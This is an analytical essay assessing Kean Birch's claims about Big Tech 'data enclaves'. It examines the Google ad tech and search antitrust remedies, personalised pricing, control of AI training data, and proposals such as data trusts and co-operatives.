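Brinkema had to define a market before she could find a monopoly, and the government lost its claim about advertiser networks because it failed to define one. Her ruling therefore seems to conflict with Birch's title. But the markets she defined are for software services, in which publishers choose an ad server and an exchange, while Birch is mainly writing about the advertising space traded on the exchange.

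A farming town with one cattle auction illustrates the difference. If the auctioneer charges a 20 per cent commission because farmers have nowhere else to go, he has a monopoly, but farmers can still learn from the bids what their cattle are worth. If he also ignores some of the bids, or shows one buyer what the others have offered, the prices become misleading. Brinkema found both kinds of abuse at Google, so her ruling supports more of Birch's argument than an ordinary finding of monopoly would.

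The evidence does not support the conclusion that no market was left. Even in the states' example, the ad space went to the highest bidder, and a higher bid from another company's tool would have raised the publisher's income. "Rigged market" seems a better description than "no market". Publishers and advertisers also had some alternatives outside the exchange. Gilbert, for example, moved part of his advertising budget to television and direct mail.

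The argument is even weaker when Birch extends it from one exchange to the whole economy. He supports this with figures from a 2020 congressional report, such as the estimate that half of US online shopping goes through Amazon. That is a very large share for one company, but the other half of online shopping and nearly all shopping in physical stores take place elsewhere.

Calling the exchange a rigged market suggests a different remedy from calling it a pseudo-market. A government that sees a rigged market will try to restore competition. Birch ends his essay by warning that if markets are gone, regulators who return to their old ways of thinking will fail, and he wants people to "think beyond the market". Yet the Justice Department won in Virginia with the Sherman Act, an antitrust law from 1890. Parts of the order also address the problems Birch describes by requiring Google to share data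 with competitors and explain its auctions.

Birch could fairly answer that a court victory does not by itself make a market work. Google kept AdX's fee at 20 per cent for more than ten years before any US court intervened. Montoya writes that the government presented evidence that Google invented new tactics whenever it withdrew an unpopular policy. US enforcers have now failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's control of the business to continue.

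The order will be a rough test of Birch's view. If AdX's fee falls and other exchanges win business over the six years, competition law will have repaired something Birch believed was beyond repair. If nothing changes, Birch's case will look stronger, though the European Commission could argue just as fairly that the remedy was too weak.

### Different prices for different people

Birch's other example of a failing market is personalised pricing, in which a seller uses what it knows about each customer to charge her as much as she will pay. He suggests that a shop could charge him more for science fiction books because his Amazon purchases show that he likes them, but he gives no evidence that Amazon does this. He says there are already "clear examples" in Uber's surge pricing and in what the dating app Tinder charges its users.

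Uber's surge pricing is a poor example. Fares go up when many people want a ride at once, which can bring out more drivers and persuade some passengers to wait. This is very close to what Hayek thought prices were for, and Uber can do it without knowing anything about a particular passenger.

Tinder fits better because it has charged different people different prices for the same service. In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court allowed a lawsuit to proceed over the app's higher prices for users aged 30 and over. But a business needs only a date of birth to charge by age, and cinemas have long done so. To show that a data enclave was responsible for the price differences, Birch would need evidence that prices varied with data only Tinder held, such as how often someone used the app or how many matches they got.

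Personalised prices also do not harm every buyer. Suppose a book costs €5 to supply, one reader would pay €20 for it and another would pay €8. A shop that must charge one price makes the most profit at €20, so the second reader goes without. If it can charge each reader what they would pay, both get the book, though the shop keeps all the benefit. The loss that matters most to Birch's argument is that when every customer sees a private price, nobody outside the firm can tell what the product usually sells for, including competitors deciding whether to offer it for less.

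### Bilal's review

Google's advertising business and Tinder's prices are also the two case studies that Bilal names in his December 2025 review of *Data Enclaves*. He finds the book "relatively light on empirical details" beyond them and wanted to see how firms in different sectors value data. He praises its clear concepts and the way it combines science and technology studies with political economy and research on accounting. Bilal is at York University, where Birch teaches, so his criticisms probably deserve more weight than his praise.

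Bilal thinks the discussion of Google's advertising clearly shows how data enclaves work. This seems too generous if the book relies on Google's Project Bernanke as heavily as the essay does, because that scheme depended on Google running the auction, not on what it knew about the reader.

He also criticises the book for paying little attention to the Global South, where Big Tech collects data too, but under different laws from those in North America and Europe. The advertising case supports this criticism, because Brinkema found that Google monopolised worldwide markets and her order will apply worldwide. A newspaper in Nairobi or Lima that sells advertising space through AdX therefore has as much at stake as one in New York.

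## Control over AI training data and proposals for sharing it

Birch argues that firms living on rents also innovate to protect those rents. He calls this "parasitic innovation", meaning innovation aimed more at extending control and extracting value than at making something useful. As Bilal describes the book's argument, firms do this when they lock users into ecosystems, exploit their vulnerabilities, get round regulation and maximise engagement for profit. The endless scroll on Facebook and Instagram seems to be an example, since Birch writes in his Transnational Institute essay *There Are No Markets Anymore* that companies introduced it because they knew it led to addictive behaviour.

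Few products are purely parasitic. Endless scrolling also saves people from clicking through pages, and an app store that charges developers a commission also screens out malicious software. Calling a product parasitic requires evidence of what the firm wanted from a feature, or of what users would choose if they could easily leave.

### Birch's claim about AI

According to the publisher's description of *Data Enclaves*, Big Tech "controls the future development of key technologies like artificial intelligence". The summary of the book's fourth chapter refers more cautiously to a "problematic first-mover advantage".

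In his 2023 policy briefing, Birch argues that AI developers need large datasets to train their systems, and that a few firms have collected so much personal data that he calls their holdings monopolies. These firms can therefore develop AI ahead of everyone else, and start-ups that might have challenged them may never emerge. In the Transnational Institute essay, he adds that, secrecy aside, few competitors can afford the computing capacity needed to exploit the data.

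Birch's reasoning supports the claim that firms with data enclaves have a head start in AI, but only if the enclaves hold the data that AI developers need. It does not support the much stronger claim that these firms control the technology and can decide what others may build, since a firm can lose a head start. He wrote the briefing in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it does not discuss chatbots or the text they learn from.

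Other writers have since applied similar arguments to generative AI. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, describes data as a "strategic lever" that dominant firms use to extend their power as they build AI into search, advertising and cloud services. *From open internet to open intelligence* (Brookings, 2026), a speech to a European Parliament event, warned that Big Tech would become "Big AI" through its computing power, data and distribution. These claims are broader than Birch's, because a firm could dominate through its data centres or its hold on smartphones without having any special data.

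### Who holds the training data

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, first teaching the model to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, much of it from the public web. No one firm owns this text. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes free copies of billions of web pages, and OpenAI took most of the text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, from that archive. A newcomer can use the same archive or run its own crawler, a program that copies web pages.

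Crawling websites has become harder. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Google has an advantage because a site that blocks its search crawler risks disappearing from Google's results. Reddit, a discussion site whose users' posts anyone can read, has sold Google and OpenAI access to those posts, and in June 2025 it sued Anthropic for allegedly copying posts without a licence. Kuerbis and Mueller (2022) had already described platforms withdrawing user data from open or shared arrangements in *Exploring the role of data enclosure in the digital political economy*. In this case, however, the firm closing off the data, Reddit, is not part of Big Tech.

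Publishers control another source, their archives of news, books and reference works. A newcomer with enough money can license many of these. *The New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025 while suing OpenAI. Developers can also buy printed books and scan them, which a California judge found lawful in a case against Anthropic in June 2025. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). A payment of that size would bankrupt most start-ups.

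Some archives are too expensive for rivals to use, or closed to them entirely. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that this was not fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The Rio Times reports that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle whether chatbot developers may train on copyrighted text.

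Anyone may copy the court decisions, but ROSS lacked the summaries that Westlaw's editors had written over many years. It could have paid lawyers to write new ones, but Thomson Reuters had spread that cost over decades of subscriptions. The case shows that control of a data set can keep out a competitor, as Birch would expect. It does not support his claim about Big Tech's personal data, because Thomson Reuters is not one of his five firms, the summaries are not personal data, and copyright stopped ROSS.

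Big Tech's most exclusive data are private platform records such as emails, purchase histories and search logs. Newcomers cannot crawl or buy most of these records, and even the firms that hold them face limits on how they can use them. For example, when Meta began training AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram data in May 2025, it used adults' public posts but left out private messages.

Search logs are especially hard to replace. When many people search for "jaguar speed" and skip a page about cars to click on one about animals, Google learns which page to put first. A smaller search engine gets fewer searches, so it improves more slowly and has more trouble attracting users. Chatbots that look up current information have the same problem. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search technology and Google had refused.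 Birch's claim is strongest for search data, though there it concerns how well a chatbot searches the web rather than how well it reasons or writes.

The later stages of training use examples of good answers and people's judgements of which answer is better. AI companies get some of this material from their own users' conversations and ratings, which competitors cannot see. A newcomer can pay people to write and rate answers, or use another model to produce examples. These substitutes work fairly well for general questions about history, but they reveal less about what large numbers of users ask for and where they give up.

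### Firms that began without a data enclave

Having a large store of personal data does not appear to decide which companies build the strongest AI models. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owned a search engine or a social network when it started. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all have enormous stores of personal data, but none of them has a model of its own in that group.

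ICLE, a US law and economics think tank, told Canada's competition authority that people had once called Google's "data monopoly" unassailable and were now making similar claims about generative AI. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), an article in a US law journal, argues that engineers have found ways to train models with less data and at lower cost, and that developers of specialised models need the right data more than vast amounts of user data. The Westlaw case complicates the second point, because one competitor may own the right data.

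OpenAI and Anthropic still needed Big Tech's computing power, which led them into partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon, according to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* adds that large technology firms use venture capital to gain early access to start-ups' knowledge and to steer their research. Birch may therefore be right that Big Tech can influence the direction of AI, but this influence seems to come more from money and data centres than from personal data, so sharing data would do little to reduce it.

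Other companies may not be able to repeat the two companies' success, because the two collected much of their early text before websites began blocking crawlers and courts began hearing copyright claims. A company starting in 2026 can copy better methods, but it can freely use less of the web.

### The AI companies' own data stores

A defender of Birch could reply that OpenAI and Anthropic now have data enclaves. OpenAI trains on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic generally did not train on consumers' chats until August 2025, when it began asking users for permission, with the setting on by default. If users agree, it keeps their chats for up to five years. These stores meet Birch's definition of a data enclave, since each company gathers the data through its own product and controls who can use it.

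In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) worry that AI laboratories could come to replace the businesses that depend on them. A few laboratories serve millions of companies and are building their products deep into the operations of their most valuable customers. If an insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims, for example, the agent's records show which cases are difficult and how experienced staff resolve them, which is much of what someone would need to start a competing insurer. OpenAI and Anthropic say that by default they do not train on business customers' data, so for now this is a warning about what they could do.

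It is also unclear how much an advantage in user data matters. ChatGPT had far more users than Anthropic's Claude in its first years, but Anthropic caught up. User data might matter more for agents that carry out long tasks, because little public text shows how people do their jobs step by step. The reply preserves the idea of a data enclave but weakens Birch's link between enclaves and the five firms.

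### Sharing Google's search data

Courts and regulators have gone furthest in opening up search data. In August 2024 the US judge Amit Mehta found that Google had an illegal monopoly in general search and search text advertising. The US District Court (2025) made new findings about generative AI before deciding how to "pry open" those markets. Mehta issued his final judgment in December 2025 (Sharma, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, 2026).

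Google must give "Qualified Competitors" some of its search index (the catalogue of web pages from which it draws results) and some data on how people use those results. It does not have to share advertising data, and the US District Court narrowed the other data sets to fit what Google had done wrong. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticises the court for giving competitors only one snapshot of the index, which will go out of date. To qualify, a company must plan to compete in search or search advertising and meet security standards, so an AI company that offers web search could probably apply. A technical committee advises on which companies to certify, according to the US District Court (2026).

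In May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing part of his judgment, though sharing was still months away, MLex (2026) reported. He allowed Google to ask again, and the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access. Both sides have appealed. The government wants to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), while Google wants the whole monopoly ruling overturned. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

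The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer search data to other search engines since March 2024, without the EU first having to prove a monopoly. Google's first offer attracted little interest. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, the data were on average four and a half months old on arrival, and Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This rule removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique searches. Small search engines need help with these rare searches, whereas any search engine can learn what people want when they type a common one such as "weather".

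In July 2026 the European Commission told Google how to comply. According to its *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), Google must share fresher and more detailed data for up to five years per recipient, at a price that generally reflects the cost of sharing. Google had until November 2026 to finish the data set and has until January 2027 to make its price offer. Chatbots with search functions are eligible, though Google had tried to exclude them. Recipients must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. They must also have offered search there for two years or, if they are newer, have raised more than €50 million.

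The European Commission allows AI companies to use Google's data only to improve search and forbids them to train general-purpose AI models on it. A chatbot company can therefore use the data to learn which web page best answers a question, but not to train the model that writes the answer. The order covers search, where Birch's claim is strongest, but not the rest of AI training.

Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out that the pricing gives Google a strong incentive to delay sharing or to make the data less useful, because Google earns almost nothing from sharing and helps its competitors.

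### Privacy and useful data

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, objected that the order would expose Europeans' searches to "unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation (Associated Press, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). The risk is real, although Google benefits from making this argument. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs without users' names, and journalists identified some users by reading their searches in sequence.

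The Commission's rules limit any linked sequence to three searches and remove searches that contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses. Each user must also belong to a group of at least 1,000 people who share a location, device type and language, up from 50 in an April draft. Recipients must keep the data apart from their other records and pass yearly audits. But as Wolters Kluwer notes, a search that contains only common words can still be unique. For example, someone might describe an unusual family dispute without using rare terms.

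Anonymisation also protects only the person who searched. If a user looks up a local doctor and the doctor's name stays in the data, anonymisation does not protect the doctor, although general data protection law still applies. Anu Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, made this point to the Commission in May and warned that its measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances.

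Any regulator that opens an enclave faces a trade-off, because removing more detail from the data protects people better but leaves competitors with less to learn from. AI makes this harder because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them for strangers, and a company cannot simply delete one record from a trained model as it would from a database.

### Birch's options for governing data

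One proposal is to treat personal data as individual property or to make firms pay for it. Birch mentions the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, who argue for payment in *Radical Markets* (2018). Birch objects that one person's data is worth little. By Evans's figure, Meta's entire free cash flow, divided among its daily users, would have given each less than a dollar a month. Ownership is also hard to assign, since a conversation between two friends could belong to either of them.

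Paying people for their data also fails to solve what Birch calls the "collective inference problem". A firm can predict a woman's tastes or health from data about people like her, even if she sells the firm none of her own. Her refusal protects her only if enough other people refuse too. This is Birch's best argument for collective control. It also applies to AI, because a model trained on millions of patients' records can be used to infer things about someone who never shared one.

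Public data trusts would hold data on everyone's behalf and oversee access. Birch thinks they could open data to uses that people support, but doubts they would stop Big Tech from obtaining the data or limit how these firms used it. Open access to AI training data might even help the largest firms most, since they have the computing power to use it.

Data co-operatives would give particular groups or communities control over their own data. Birch likes their local accountability but says they would take considerable effort to run, especially in handling members' worries about privacy. He does not mention that the inference problem he describes would affect co-operatives too. A co-operative of diabetic patients that sold access to its records would also reveal something about diabetics who never joined.

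Birch seems to favour an idea that the scholar Barbara Prainsack developed from work on health data. Trusts would hold personal data, and anyone who wanted to use the data would have to show a direct and identifiable benefit to society. The public could refuse some uses altogether, such as profiling marginalised groups. Birch raises no objection to this proposal, which would answer his complaint that ordinary trusts set no clear limits. It also fits the final chapter of *Data Enclaves*, whose summary calls for society to set the goals of digital innovation before Big Tech develops new products.

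Prainsack's condition works best when the data user has one purpose. A hospital that wants to train a model to detect skin cancer can state the benefit, and a trust can check whether the model detects cancer. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance. The same model might help a doctor diagnose a patient and an insurer reject claims. A trust could refuse all such training and lose the good uses, or approve it and have little control over the bad ones.

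The Commission's order on search data already contains many of the rules that such a trust would need. It limits what companies may use the data for, keeps the data separate and requires outside audits. But the Commission chose competition in search as the purpose, and recipients do not have to show any wider benefit to society. The Commission also avoided the problem of general-purpose models by banning companies from training them on the data.
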